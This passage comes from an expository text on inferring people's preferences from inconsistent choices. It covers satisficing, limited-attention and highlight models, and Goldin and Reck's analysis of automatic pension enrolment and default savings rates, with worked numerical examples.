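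The same data give the opposite answer if the person examines the options in the order c, a, b. We then learn little from their choice of c on Monday, because they saw c first. On Friday they passed over c and took a, so c was not good enough, and neither was b, which ranks below it. By the same reasoning as before, the true ranking is a, c, b. On Monday, the person's standard was low enough for c to pass. For every order of examination, the better of a and c is the one the person examines later.

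Rubinstein and Salant also consider a process of small errors, which suits people who report rankings in a survey. The person may swap neighbouring options in the true ranking, in several places at once, but each option can be swapped at most once. Swapped options remain neighbours, so if another option separates two options in a displayed ranking, those two must be in their true order. On Monday a separates c from b, so c is better than b. On Friday c separates a from b, so a is better than b. The options a and c are neighbours in both displayed rankings, and swapping them turns either ranking into the other. The true ranking could therefore be either c, a, b or a, c, b, and no other ranking fits.

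This process can sometimes identify a ranking that the person has never expressed. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a voter who ranks three parties Left, Centre, Right on one occasion and Centre, Right, Left on another. The first answer shows that the voter prefers Left to Right, and the second shows that they prefer Centre to Left, so their true ranking is Centre, Left, Right.

Choices can also refute a conjecture about the process. In one variant of satisficing, the person cannot go back and must take the last option if none is good enough. Someone who examines the options alphabetically and takes c on Mondays has found a and b unsatisfactory, so they would have to take b from a menu of only a and b. The person in the example takes a, which rules this variant out. Ordinary satisficing in alphabetical order would also fail if the person chose according to the ranking b, a, c on Wednesdays.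 Those choices would imply that b is better than a, while Monday's choices imply that a is better than b.

When several conjectures remain, Rubinstein and Salant keep every ranking that fits at least one of them. For Monday and Friday, the only thing these rankings have in common is that b is worst, which already follows from P\*. A conjecture adds to P\* here only if the analyst has a reason to prefer it to the others.

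A record of the frame could supply the missing information. Suppose a website highlights some options, and a highlight can move an option up the person's ranking but never down. If an option without a highlight ranks above another, the person must truly prefer it. If the site highlighted a every Friday and nothing on Mondays, Monday's ranking would be the true one. If it instead highlighted c on Mondays and a on Fridays, the true order of a and c would remain unknown.

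### An option that wins every time but is worse

Although P\* never overrules a choice, it may not be a safe minimum for every model to build on. Rubinstein and Salant give an example in which a model contradicts it. A person ranks four options c, b, a, d on one occasion and d, b, a, c on another. Both rankings put b above a, as does P\*.

In this example, the analyst assumes that when the person gets two options the wrong way round, any option that truly ranks between them still appears between them, so all three appear in reverse order. Under this assumption, every ranking that fits the data puts a above b.

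To see why, suppose that b is truly above a, and ask where d belongs:

- If d is above both, the true order is d, b, a. The first displayed ranking puts a above d, so the three should appear in reverse as a, b, d. They appear as b, a, d.
- If d is below both, the true order is b, a, d. The second displayed ranking puts d above b, so the three should appear as d, a, b. They appear as d, b, a.

So d must lie between b and a. The same argument with the displayed rankings exchanged shows that c does too. This leaves the rankings b, d, c, a and b, c, d, a. The first displayed ranking has c above b, so if the true ranking were b, d, c, a, d should appear between them, but it appears below both. The second displayed ranking rules out b, c, d, a in the same way.

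The rankings that do fit are c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c. If the truth is c, a, b, d, the person swapped the neighbours a and b on the first occasion and reversed the whole ranking on the second. Both mistakes, one small and one large, put b above a.

The example proves that people may not prefer what they choose, even when all their choices agree. It gives weaker support for placing a above b, because another process fits the same data and implies the reverse. A satisficer who examines the options in the order c, b, a, d and finds them all good enough displays the ranking c, b, a, d. If only d is good enough, a satisficer whose true ranking is d, b, a, c displays that true ranking. Given this order of examination, no other true ranking fits the data, and this one puts b above a.

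### Options that go unnoticed

A person may also fail to choose what they prefer because they have not noticed it. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) models people who choose the best option they notice, while the analyst sees only the menus and the choices. Unless the analyst assumes some limit on what people might overlook, any ranking fits any choices, because each person may have noticed only the option they chose.

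Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore assume that removing an option a person has not noticed does not change which options they notice. They call a pattern of attention with this property an *attention filter*. The assumption holds for someone who reads only the first page of search results, or who considers only the three cheapest suppliers. It also holds for someone who decides rationally which options are worth inspecting, unless the menu itself conveys information about those options. It fails if taking an overlooked product off a crowded shelf makes the shopper notice another one.

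Under this assumption, if removing an option that the person did not choose changes their choice, they must have noticed that option. Otherwise they would still be picking the best of the same set of noticed options. They must also have preferred their original choice to the removed option, since they had noticed both. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that these comparisons, and those that follow from them by transitivity, are the only preferences that can be inferred from the choices. If the comparisons form a cycle, the choices are inconsistent with the model.

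In the earlier example, a person chooses a over b, b over c, c over a, and a from all three. Removing b from the full menu changes the choice from a to c. Under this approach, that implies the person noticed b and likes a better, but it is the only preference the choices reveal. P\* also placed b above c, but the person may like c best and overlook it whenever b is on the menu.

In another of their examples, the model and P\* lead to opposite conclusions. A supermarket sells x, y, z and t in two aisles that hold two products each. It fills the first aisle first and always puts y and z there when it has them. The boxes for x and y are too big to share an aisle, and t goes into the first aisle only if space remains after the other products are placed. One customer visits only the first aisle and, unknown to the analyst, ranks the products t, x, z, y.

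| Products in the shop | First aisle | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z, t | y, z | z |
| x, z, t | x, z | x |
| x, t | x, t | t |

When y is in stock, x is always in the second aisle, so the customer never buys x when y is available. P\* therefore ranks y above x. Under the attention model, the first change of purchase shows that the customer prefers z to y, and the second shows that they prefer x to z. The model therefore ranks x above y, which matches the true ranking.

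Bernheim and Rangel's method offers a partial answer because it excludes choices by people who misunderstood what was available. An analyst who knew that this customer never enters the second aisle could drop the misleading purchases. But the analyst would have to learn this from something other than the purchases, and would then hardly need the attention filter.

The model often reveals very little about real people's preferences. Freer and Nosratabadi (2023), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, applied it to choices from an earlier experiment in which a full ranking would contain 45 comparisons. They could recover no preferences for 63 per cent of participants, and the average was about one comparison per person. They recovered so little because consistent choices reveal no preferences in this model. Someone who never changes their choice when an unchosen option is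 removed may be noticing every option or only the one they choose.

Freer and Nosratabadi then added the assumption that people notice at least two options on any menu with two or more. This let them recover at least five comparisons for every participant and nine on average, about a third of what they would have recovered by assuming full attention. Fewer than 1 per cent of the participants who fitted the original model failed to fit the stricter one. The new assumption therefore yields much more information while excluding few participants, but the low failure rate also means that the choices barely test it. Most of the additional comparisons depend on accepting that people rarely choose without comparing anything.

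### The argument over models

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, defend using models to decide what is good for people who choose inconsistently. According to the summary by Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Moscati (2014) in their *Introduction* to the same journal issue, they argue that an analyst should describe the mental process that may have produced the choices and derive a condition that the choices must meet if the description is right. Choices are the main evidence, and an experiment can refute the model if participants' choices break the condition. But Manzini and Mariotti also accept evidence from surveys, people's reports of their state of mind while choosing, and physiological measurements.

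They acknowledge three difficulties. Different models may allow the same choices, the parts of a single model may have several interpretations, and even with one model and one interpretation, several versions of the details, such as the true ranking, may fit the choices. Two models illustrate the first difficulty. In one, a person settles on a category, such as Mexican restaurants, and then picks the best option in it. In the other, the person picks the best option that they can justify to themselves. Both models imply that if someone chooses x over y from the pair and also chooses x from a large menu containing both, they never choose y from a smaller menu that contains both and is drawn from the large one. Choices that meet this condition cannot show which of the two models the person followed.

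Manzini and Mariotti suggest choosing the more parsimonious model in such cases, and illustrate this with a measure proposed by Reinhard Selten. The measure is the share of observations that a model fits minus the share of all conceivable observations that it would fit, so a model that would fit almost anything scores low even if it fits all the data.

In the Monday and Friday example, the three options have six possible rankings, which form 15 different pairs. Satisficing in alphabetical order could produce 7 of them, and small errors that swap neighbouring options could produce 12. Both processes fit the pair that the person displayed, so satisficing scores 1 − 7/15, or about 0.53, and small errors score 1 − 12/15, or 0.2. But satisficing in the order c, a, b could also produce 7 pairs, so it scores 0.53 as well. Parsimony therefore favours satisficing over small errors but doesn't settle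 whether the person prefers a or c, because the two orders of examination tie.

More evidence could distinguish the two cases. An observer might see which option the person looks at first, or simply ask. More choices could also help. On a day when all three options were good enough, someone who examined them alphabetically would choose as if they ranked them a, b, c, but someone who examined c first and truly ranked them a, c, b could never choose that way.

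Bernheim and Rangel object to relying on models in this way because the models may contain assumptions that no one could check against choices. Bernheim also sees serious conceptual difficulties in recovering hidden objectives from inconsistent choices. In the satisficing model, an analyst can use choices to test whether the person goes back when nothing is good enough, but not whether "good enough" reflects what the person wants or, say, what their parents would approve of. If it reflects the parents' approval, every choice stays the same, but the analyst recovers the parents' ranking. A later section covers the general proof that choices alone cannot separate a person's aims from their errors.

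Both sides of this dispute rely on assumptions of this kind. Bernheim and Rangel have to decide which choices count, and the supermarket example shows that their method can go wrong if they count too many. Their assumptions are weaker than the other side's, so their conclusions usually are too. When P\* does not settle the important comparison, as with a and c, an analyst who wants an answer needs evidence about the process, and the choices may not provide enough.

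### Testing the effect of a highlight

Choices can thoroughly test the assumptions of some models. One such model is in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025), which studies shops whose range of products stays the same while the set of highlighted products changes. A highlight might be a "best-seller" banner or a place in the window. Each product x has a value u(x), and a highlight raises it by v(x), which may be zero but never negative. Highlighting one product does not affect the value of any other. This increase is similar to the default bonus, except that several products can have a bonus at once.

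Under the model, removing the highlight from a product that a person did not choose must leave their choice unchanged, since it only makes a losing product look worse. If someone buys x when y is highlighted but z when nothing is, the model is wrong. Cheung and Masatlioglu prove that if the analyst has seen a person's choices for every set of up to three highlighted products, and those choices meet this condition, then the model fits them.

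Sales figures usually show only the share of people who buy each product. In the *random utility* version of the model, each person has their own values and their own response to highlights, and the shares add up their choices. The version also covers one person whose values vary from occasion to occasion. Cheung and Masatlioglu give an example in which the shares look plausible but are impossible under the model:

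| Highlighted products | Share buying a |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| b only | 45% |
| c only | 45% |
| b and c | 10% |

It seems natural for a to lose customers when its rivals are highlighted, but it loses too many. Highlighting b alone draws 25 per cent of all buyers away from a, and so does highlighting c alone. Anyone who leaves a when both are highlighted must leave for b or c. If they leave for b, they prefer highlighted b to a, so they would also have left if only b had been highlighted. The same is true of c. At most 50 per cent of buyers can therefore leave when both are highlighted, so at least 20 per cent should still buy a, but only 10 per cent do.

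The general test requires that sums like 0.70 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.10 never be negative. This one equals −0.10, so the shares in the example fail. Cheung and Masatlioglu prove that if the shares for every possible set of highlights pass all such tests, including similar ones for highlighted products, then some population of people who follow the model could have produced those shares. An analyst who has only a few of the shares can still refute the model, as in the example, but cannot confirm it.

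Choices that pass the tests only partly identify preferences. Even for one person, they identify only which product is best when none is highlighted, which products can overtake it when highlighted, and how those products rank when all are highlighted. If c is best without highlights, and a and b both overtake it when highlighted, the choices do not show whether a or b is better without a highlight. Different mixtures of people can also produce the same shares.

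The tests also do not establish which set of values represents what people want, because the shares would be the same whether a highlight distracts shoppers or informs them. If it only distracts them, u is the natural guide to preference. But shoppers may reasonably take an endorsement as information about quality, and then the values that include v may be the better guide.

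## Joining a pension plan by default or by request

P\* requires the same person's choices under every frame, so it is difficult to apply to company pension records, which usually show each worker under only one default. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020), Goldin and Reck work out what such records can still reveal about preferences. They use data from a large American employer that changed its default.

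Madrian and Shea (2000) had already used these data in *The Power of Suggestion* to measure how the change affected saving. The employer, a health care and insurance company, offered a 401(k) plan, an American retirement account into which workers pay part of their salary. Until April 1998, workers who wanted to join had to fill in a form or telephone. The company then began to enrol new workers automatically, at 3 per cent of salary, unless they opted out. Under both systems, workers could contribute up to 15 per cent of salary. Once they had worked there for a year, the company added 50 cents for every dollar they contributed, on the first 6 per cent of salary.

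Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018) reports data on 4,185 workers hired in the year before the change and 5,702 hired in the year after. Enrolment was 49.1 per cent in the earlier group, who had to opt in, and 85.9 per cent in the later group, who were enrolled unless they opted out. An economist who took these choices at face value would conclude from the earlier group that about half of workers prefer to be in the plan, and from the later group that about six in seven do.

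### Four assumptions

D is 0 for a worker who has to opt in and 1 for a worker who has to opt out. Y<sub>i</sub>(0) is 1 if worker i would enrol under opt-in and 0 if not, and Y<sub>i</sub>(1) is the same for opt-out. Y\*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the worker prefers to be enrolled. The analyst sees either Y<sub>i</sub>(0) or Y<sub>i</sub>(1) for each worker, but never Y\*<sub>i</sub>. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions about these variables.

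| Assumption | In symbols | In the pension plan |
|---|---|---|
| Frame separability | Y\*<sub>i</sub> does not depend on D | The default does not change whether a worker prefers to be enrolled |
| Frame exogeneity | (Y<sub>i</sub>(0), Y<sub>i</sub>(1)) is independent of D<sub>i</sub> | The default a worker faces is unrelated to how that worker would choose under either default |
| Consistency principle | If Y<sub>i</sub>(0) = Y<sub>i</sub>(1), both equal Y\*<sub>i</sub> | A worker who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers that choice |
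| Frame monotonicity | Y<sub>i</sub>(1) ≥ Y<sub>i</sub>(0) for everyone | Nobody would join by request but leave after automatic enrolment |

Frame separability fails when the supposed frame changes what people want. For example, the season affects whether hot chocolate or ice cream is better, so someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer is not responding to a frame. The nuisance of filling in a form does not violate the assumption, provided it does not affect which outcome the worker prefers.

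Madrian and Shea concluded that many workers took the default as investment advice from the company. Goldin and Reck reply that workers hired before automatic enrolment began did not move their contributions to the new default rate, as they might have done if they had seen it as a recommendation. This is some evidence that workers did not take the default as advice on how much to save, but new workers could still have taken automatic enrolment as advice to join.

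This company changed the default for everyone hired after a certain date, so frame exogeneity is not guaranteed as it would be under random assignment. The two groups were similar, but the automatically enrolled workers were somewhat younger, and about 58 per cent of them earned less than $30,000, compared with 48 per cent of the others. Madrian and Shea attribute most of the differences to the earlier group's longer service, since pay rises with time and younger and lower-paid workers leave sooner.

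Length of service also affects enrolment directly. Only 37 per cent of the opt-in workers had joined when they had been at the company for 3 to 15 months. A year later 49.4 per cent had, very close to the figure Goldin and Reck use. The automatically enrolled workers reached 86 per cent with only 3 to 15 months of service. Joining was also worth more to the opt-in workers at the later date, because they then qualified for the company's contributions, which most of the newer workers did not. But the 37 per cent figure is also an imperfect comparison, because those workers had been eligible to join for only three months. Until April 1998 everyone had to wait a year. Madrian and Shea found that ending this wait made little difference in the longer run. Workers hired a year earlier, who had waited, had an enrolment rate of 48.7 per cent after the same length of service as the group at 49.4 per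 cent.

The consistency principle fails if a bias leads someone to make the same mistake under both defaults. For instance, present bias could lead a worker to refuse automatic enrolment for slightly higher pay this month, and the same worker would not ask to join either. Goldin and Reck's method would count this as a preference for staying out. To detect the mistake, an analyst would need choices from another setting, such as decisions about enrolling at a later date.

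Goldin and Reck estimate that, among workers under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most of those unaffected by the default preferred not to enrol. These workers may have been especially prone to present bias, or they may have expected to leave within two years, before the company's contributions became theirs to keep. Goldin and Reck favour the second explanation because groups with a stronger estimated preference for enrolling also stayed longer. Differences in estimated preferences accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation between groups in how many workers were still there after two years. But present bias would produce the same pattern if it were more common in groups with high turnover.

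A worker who would have joined the plan if left alone, but opts out because they resent being enrolled automatically, violates frame monotonicity. If such workers were common in any part of the company, automatic enrolment might have reduced participation there. Goldin and Reck divided the workforce by pay, age, sex and ethnicity and found higher participation under automatic enrolment in every group. This check would miss a few such workers in each group, because many more workers moved the other way.

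### Finding the consistent choosers

A worker can respond to the two defaults in four ways. The letters in the last column stand for the share of workers of each type, and the four shares add up to 1.

| Type | Has to opt in | Has to opt out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always enrols | Enrols | Enrols | a |
| Never enrols | Stays out | Stays out | n |
| Follows the default | Stays out | Enrols | f |
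| Defies the default | Enrols | Stays out | r |

The consistent choosers are those who always or never enrol. Write Y(0) for the enrolment rate under opt-in and Y(1) for the rate under opt-out. If the two groups of workers are alike, then

Y(0) = a + r and Y(1) = a + f.

Everyone who stays out under opt-out either never enrols or defies the default, so 1 − Y(1) = n + r.

Frame monotonicity means that r is zero. The share who always enrol is then just Y(0), and the share who never enrol is 1 − Y(1). By the consistency principle, the first group prefers to be enrolled and the second does not. Among consistent choosers, the share who prefer to be enrolled is therefore

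a / (a + n) = Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1)).

In the pension data, 49.1 per cent of workers enrol whatever the default, and 14.1 per cent never enrol. Together they make up 63.2 per cent of the workforce, and 77.7 per cent of them (0.491/0.632) prefer to be enrolled. The remaining 36.8 per cent of workers follow the default.

The method works because a worker who goes against the default reveals their type. Someone who asks to join would also have stayed in after automatic enrolment, and someone who opts out would never have asked to join. A worker who accepts the default could be either of the other two types. The analyst cannot tell which, but can infer how many workers of each type there are from the group that faced the other default.

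The problem with length of service affects the result fairly little. With Madrian and Shea's earlier figure of 37 per cent for opt-in enrolment and 86 per cent for opt-out, consistent choosers would be only 51 per cent of the workforce, but 73 per cent of them would still prefer to be enrolled.

If some workers do defy the default, the formula misclassifies them. Those who face opt-in look as if they always enrol, and those who face opt-out look as if they never do. Because the two groups are alike, this adds the same number of percentage points to each side and pulls the result towards one half. Removing them gives a true share of

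(0.491 − r) / (0.632 − 2r).

Without frame monotonicity, 77.7 per cent is the minimum share of consistent choosers who prefer to be enrolled. The share would be 82.9 per cent if 5 per cent of workers defied the default, and 90.5 per cent if 10 per cent did. If the formula had given a figure below half, that figure would have been a maximum.

This is the final answer for anyone who believes that people swayed by a default have no real preference to respect. Goldin and Reck point out that the distinction could matter in a referendum whose wording affects the result. Suppose a proposal needs a two-thirds majority, and 49 per cent of voters would say yes under either of two wordings, 21 per cent would say no under either, and 30 per cent would follow the wording. If each wording is given to a random half of voters, the yes vote is 49 + 15 = 64 per cent and the proposal fails, even though 70 per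 cent of the voters with a consistent view support it.

### Estimating the whole workforce's preferences

If the followers do have preferences, the analyst needs to know what they are. Let p be the share of followers who would prefer to be enrolled. Under all four assumptions, the share of the whole workforce with this preference is

a + pf = 0.491 + 0.368p.

The followers' choices put no limit on p, because each of them would accept either default whatever they preferred. The total is 49.1 per cent if none of them prefers to be enrolled and 85.9 per cent if all of them do. These bounds are the two enrolment rates, and they are far apart because the default affected so many people.

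Without frame monotonicity, the range is wider. At most 14.1 per cent of workers can defy the default, since only that many stay out under opt-out. If that many do, 35.0 per cent always enrol, 50.9 per cent follow the default, 14.1 per cent defy it and nobody consistently stays out. The followers and defiers might all prefer to stay out or all prefer to be enrolled, so the analyst can conclude only that at least 35.0 per cent of the workforce prefers to be enrolled.

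Dropping monotonicity also makes it possible for most people to prefer an option that only a minority chooses under either default. Suppose 60 per cent choose A when B is the default and 70 per cent choose A when A is the default. This could happen if 30 per cent always chose A, 40 per cent followed the default and 30 per cent defied it. If all the followers and defiers preferred B, 70 per cent of people would prefer it, although no more than 40 per cent chose it under either default.

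To give a single figure for the workforce, the analyst has to know how consistency and preference are related. Let C be 1 for consistent choosers and 0 for everyone else. Goldin and Reck write the relationship as

share of everyone = share of consistent choosers − cov(Y\*, C) / share who are consistent,

where the covariance, cov(Y\*, C), is positive if consistent choosers are more likely than others to prefer being enrolled. If the covariance is zero, the consistent choosers are representative and the answer is 77.7 per cent. Two theories about why people follow defaults will give the same answer, however different their psychology, if they imply the same covariance.

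The estimates for this company depend on what the analyst assumes about the covariance.

| Assumption | Followers who prefer to be enrolled | All workers who prefer to be enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Frame monotonicity only | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| Followers are no keener to enrol than consistent choosers | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| Followers have the same preferences as consistent choosers | 77.7% | 77.7% |
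| Followers have the same preferences as consistent choosers with the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| Followers are the workers with little at stake | 56.1% | 69.2% |

Goldin and Reck doubt that followers and consistent choosers have the same preferences. They applied the formula to one demographic group at a time and found that in groups where more workers chose consistently, a larger share of the consistent choosers preferred to enrol. Pay mattered most. With other observed traits held equal, workers earning over $50,000 were 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000, and the consistent choosers among them were 41 points more likely to prefer enrolling. Consistency and preference could still be uncorrelated overall if the relationship ran the other way within every group, but Goldin and Reck see little reason to expect that.

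### Matching on pay and other traits

Their fourth estimate deals with this by matching followers to similar consistent choosers. They apply the formula within each group, assuming that its followers and consistent choosers have the same preferences, and then average the results, weighted by group size.

A hypothetical company with equal numbers of high-paid and low-paid workers shows why this changes the answer. Among the high-paid, 90 per cent are consistent, and 90 per cent of those prefer to enrol. Among the low-paid, both figures are 50 per cent. The high-paid make up most of the consistent choosers, so about 76 per cent of consistent choosers overall prefer to enrol. But if followers have the same preferences as consistent choosers on similar pay, only about 57 per cent of followers prefer to enrol, because most of them are low-paid. The share among all workers is then 70 per cent,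 the average of 90 and 50.

In the real data the adjustment is small, from 77.7 to 75.0 per cent. It corrects only for traits in the records. Two women of the same age, race and pay may differ in how well they understand financial matters. If the one who understands them better is both more likely to want a pension and less likely to follow the default, matching will still overstate the share of default-followers who want to enrol.

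### A cost of deciding

Matching also fails if people follow the default because they care little which option they get. For their last estimate, Goldin and Reck assume that this is the only reason workers in the same demographic group differ in whether they follow it. As with the café customer, overriding the default has a cost, β. Let g be the value of enrollment to a worker, which is negative if the worker would rather stay out. The worker asks to join if g is above β, opts out if g is below −β, and otherwise follows the default.

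If g follows a normal distribution, both its average and β can be estimated from the two enrolment rates. Across all workers, g must be above β for 49.1 per cent and below −β for 14.1 per cent. This requires an average of 0.53 and a β of 0.55, both measured in standard deviations of g. It follows that g is above zero for 70 per cent of workers, who therefore prefer to be enrolled. The followers are the workers with g between −0.55 and 0.55, and about 57 per cent of them prefer to be enrolled. Goldin and Reck do the calculation separately for each demographic group and estimate that 69.2 per cent of all workers and 56.1 per cent of followers prefer enrolment.

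Followers are more evenly divided than other workers in this model because they come from the middle of the curve, where about as many workers slightly prefer to enrol as slightly prefer not to. This result depends on the bell curve, because the enrolment rates determine only how many workers have a strong preference in each direction. A different curve with the same two tails could have most of its middle above zero or most of it below, and it would produce the same records.

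The estimate for the whole workforce also depends on the assumption that deciding is equally difficult for every worker. In their appendix, Goldin and Reck let the difficulty vary from worker to worker, independently of how much each has to gain. When it varies a great deal, workers follow the default mainly because they find deciding difficult, so their preferences are much the same as everyone else's and the estimate approaches 77.7 per cent. When it hardly varies, the estimate approaches the figure from the model that assumes equal difficulty. The company's records cannot show how much the difficulty varies, so they cannot show where the true figure lies between these two.

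### Whose preferences matter for choosing a default

An employer choosing a default has most reason to consider the employees who will follow whichever default it sets. Goldin (2015), in *Which Way To Nudge?*, argues that policymakers often ask what the majority prefers when they should ask what people who respond to the default prefer. Those people's choices also reveal the least about their preferences.

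Goldin illustrates the problem with car insurance. In the 1990s, New Jersey's default was a cheaper policy with a limited right to sue, while Pennsylvania's was a policy with the full right to sue. Drivers in both states could choose either policy, but the default affected which one they bought. Some drivers will care more about the price and others about the extra protection, so a policymaker has no obvious way to tell which state's default was better for the drivers who followed it.

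Most workers can prefer one option while most followers prefer the other. If only 30 per cent of the followers at the pension company preferred to be enrolled, 60 per cent of the whole workforce (0.491 + 0.368 × 0.3) would still prefer it. A vote among all workers would favour enrolment, yet automatic enrolment would give 70 per cent of the people it affected the option they liked less.

Matching and the cost-of-deciding model both suggest that most followers prefer to be enrolled. Matching gives a fairly precise estimate of 70.9 per cent. The cost-of-deciding model gives an estimate of 56.1 per cent with a standard error of 4.7 points, so an even split is well within the range of sampling error. In this model, though, a bad default can harm a follower by at most β, because anyone with more to gain from the other option would have opted out.

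Counting the followers on each side does not show how much they gain or lose. Goldin and Reck explain that an analyst could estimate these amounts by observing enrolment at different prices as well as under different defaults. In a pension plan, a change in the employer's contributions would act as a change in price. The analyst would also have to assume that ranking workers by their willingness to pay for enrolment gives the same order under either default and under their true preferences. Enrolment at each price would then indicate what the plan was worth to the workers who changed their choice.

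### Making people less sensitive to the default

Another way to learn about followers is to turn some of them into consistent choosers without changing what they want. Goldin and Reck call anything that does this a *decision quality instrument*. It might be a simpler form, more time to decide, or a lighter mental load. To vary mental load, an experimenter could ask only some people to remember a ten-digit number while choosing, then compare their choices with everyone else's.

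One illustration of the method uses invented figures for an internet company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. The company tests both defaults. Here the instrument could be a simpler set of privacy controls, which the company gives to some customers at random.

| | Ordinary controls | Simpler controls |
|---|---|---|
| Share data when they have to opt in | 40% | 45% |
| Share data when they have to opt out | 65% | 50% |
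| Always share | 40% | 45% |
| Never share | 35% | 50% |
| Consistent choosers | 75% | 95% |

The last three rows come from applying the earlier method to each set of controls. The simpler controls turn 20 per cent of customers into consistent choosers. The proportion who always share data rises by 5 percentage points, and the proportion who never do rises by 15. So 5/20, or 25 per cent, of the customers whom the simpler controls made consistent prefer to share their data.

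Let a and n now stand for the proportions of customers who always and never share data, with a subscript of 0 for the ordinary controls and 1 for the simpler ones. The general formula is

(a<sub>1</sub> − a<sub>0</sub>) / [(a<sub>1</sub> + n<sub>1</sub>) − (a<sub>0</sub> + n<sub>0</sub>)].

The numerator is the increase in the proportion of customers who always share, which the analyst can measure from the choices of those who have to opt in. The denominator is the increase in the proportion of consistent choosers, here from 75 to 95 per cent.

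The original consistent choosers can also be a misleading guide to what all customers prefer. Among them, 40/75, or 53 per cent, preferred to share their data. With the simpler controls, only 5 per cent of customers still follow the default, so between 45 and 50 per cent of all customers must prefer to share. The original group showed a majority for sharing only because customers who preferred privacy were more likely to follow the default.

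This inference requires that the instrument not change people's preferences. Controls that came with a warning about data theft might persuade some customers that they wanted privacy, and an analyst using the method would mistake this for a preference they already had. The instrument must also never make a consistent chooser less consistent, and the default must affect everyone in the same direction with or without the instrument. If the instrument changes the behaviour of only a few people, the estimate will be imprecise.

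In the cost-of-deciding model, an easier way to opt out would work as an instrument. For example, lowering β from 0.55 to 0.30 would reveal the preferences of workers who gain between 0.30 and 0.55 from their better option. Using more values of β would reveal more of the curve, so the analyst could assume less about its shape. If the instrument made everyone consistent, the choices made with it would reveal the whole group's preferences, and the analyst could treat that setting as a trusted frame.

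The pension data contain no such instrument. Goldin and Reck suggest that an employer could create one by offering randomly chosen workers financial counselling or a simpler enrolment process. Counselling seems the riskier choice, since an adviser may change what workers want as well as help them act on it.

### How much people save, and who follows which default

The default also affects how much participants contribute, which is missed when enrolment is treated as a yes-or-no choice. Among participants with the same length of service, Madrian and Shea found that the average contribution was 7.4 per cent of salary under opt-in and 4.4 per cent under automatic enrolment. About three-quarters of automatically enrolled participants contributed exactly 3 per cent, the default rate, compared with around one in ten of those under opt-in.

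Automatic enrolment brought in people who would otherwise have saved nothing through the plan, but they do not account for all of the clustering at the default contribution rate of 3 per cent. Madrian and Shea calculated that if all the new participants had stayed at 3 per cent and nobody else had changed, 52.9 per cent of the workforce would have contributed at that rate. The actual figure was 65.1 per cent. The difference suggests that about one worker in eight would have joined anyway at a different rate, but saved 3 per cent because it was the default.

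In Goldin and Reck's analysis, a worker who enrols either way is a consistent chooser, even if they would contribute 6 per cent after asking to join but only 3 per cent after automatic enrolment. Goldin and Reck extend their method to menus with several ordered options, such as contribution rates, but the extension requires the frame to push everyone's choice in the same direction. Automatic enrolment raised some contributions from nothing to 3 per cent and lowered others from 6 per cent to 3, so it may satisfy frame monotonicity for whether people join but violate it for how much they save.

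A Dutch experiment gives more evidence that a default's effect depends on what people would otherwise have chosen. De Bresser and Knoef (2025), in *Different defaults affect different groups differently*, asked survey participants whether they would keep their pension contributions unchanged, or suspend or double them for one, three or five years. Pensions in the Netherlands are compulsory and generous, so saving less can be a sensible choice. The default was a three-year suspension for some participants and a three-year doubling for others.

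When suspending or doubling contributions was the default, the share choosing that option rose by 22 percentage points. According to an earlier draft, *Heterogeneous Default Effects on Retirement Saving* (2019), fewer than 10 per cent chose either option without the default, while about 60 per cent kept their contributions unchanged. The suspension default had most effect on people with low incomes and high pension entitlements, while the doubling default affected patient people, those who did not tend to procrastinate and, most of all, impulsive people.

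These were survey answers, so they may not match what people would do with their own pensions. Still, they suggest that a person's tendency to follow a default depends on the default, so an analyst cannot measure it once and use it everywhere. Someone may resist a default that raises their saving but accept one that lowers it. If an analyst used an instrument to learn the preferences of people who follow one default, they could not assume that people who follow another have the same preferences, even if both defaults changed the same number of choices.

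## Staying at the default savings rate

Most of the automatically enrolled workers in Madrian and Shea's data stayed at the default rate of 3 per cent. Some may have wanted to save 3 per cent, while others may have wanted to save 10 per cent and never got round to changing the rate. To work out which rate these workers preferred, an analyst has to know why they kept the default.

### Five explanations

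Leaving the default may take real effort. A worker has to learn how the plan works, settle on a rate and fill in a form. As in Goldin and Reck's cost-of-deciding model, a worker who stays at the default to avoid this effort loses no more by staying than the saved effort is worth to them.

Procrastination can keep a worker at the default even when switching is worthwhile. Suppose the form takes $50 worth of effort and each week at the wrong rate costs the worker $10. Because of present bias, the worker weights all future costs by 0.7. Filling in the form today costs $50, but filling it in next week seems to cost only 0.7 × (10 + 50) = $42, so the worker puts it off. If they wrongly expect each week to do it the next, they will keep putting it off. After a year they will have lost $520 to avoid a $50 task. An analyst who ignored present bias would conclude that the form cost the worker at least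 $520.

An inattentive worker never considers changing the rate. Their preferred rate could be anything, and their loss from staying could be large.

With anchoring, the default affects which rate seems right. Anchoring can also distort the choices of workers who leave the default, because they may start from 3 per cent and adjust too little. If real costs or inattention were the only problem, anyone who switched would move to the rate they preferred.

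Finally, a worker may read the default as advice, assuming that the employer picked a rate that suits most people. Staying then shows that the worker trusts the employer. A worker who learned that the employer had given the rate little thought might want a different one.

### The same records, different preferences

Suppose 100 workers join a plan with a default savings rate of 3 per cent. Seventy stay at the default, and ten move to each of 7, 8 and 9 per cent. Each year, a worker loses $20 times the square of the gap, in percentage points, between their savings rate and the one they prefer.

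One analyst believes that everyone pays attention and that switching costs $180. A worker who prefers a rate of 6 per cent would lose 20 × 3² = $180 by staying, so switching is worthwhile only for those who prefer more than 6 per cent. The analyst therefore concludes that the 70 workers who stayed prefer rates between 0 and 6 per cent.

Another analyst believes that switching costs nothing but that 70 per cent of workers never look at their rate, whatever they prefer. If so, the workers who stayed have the same preferences as those who moved.

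| | Switching cost | Inattention |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who stay at 3% | 70 | 70 |
| Rates they prefer | 0–6% | 7, 8 and 9% in equal numbers |
| Loss from staying | At most $180 each | $513 each on average |

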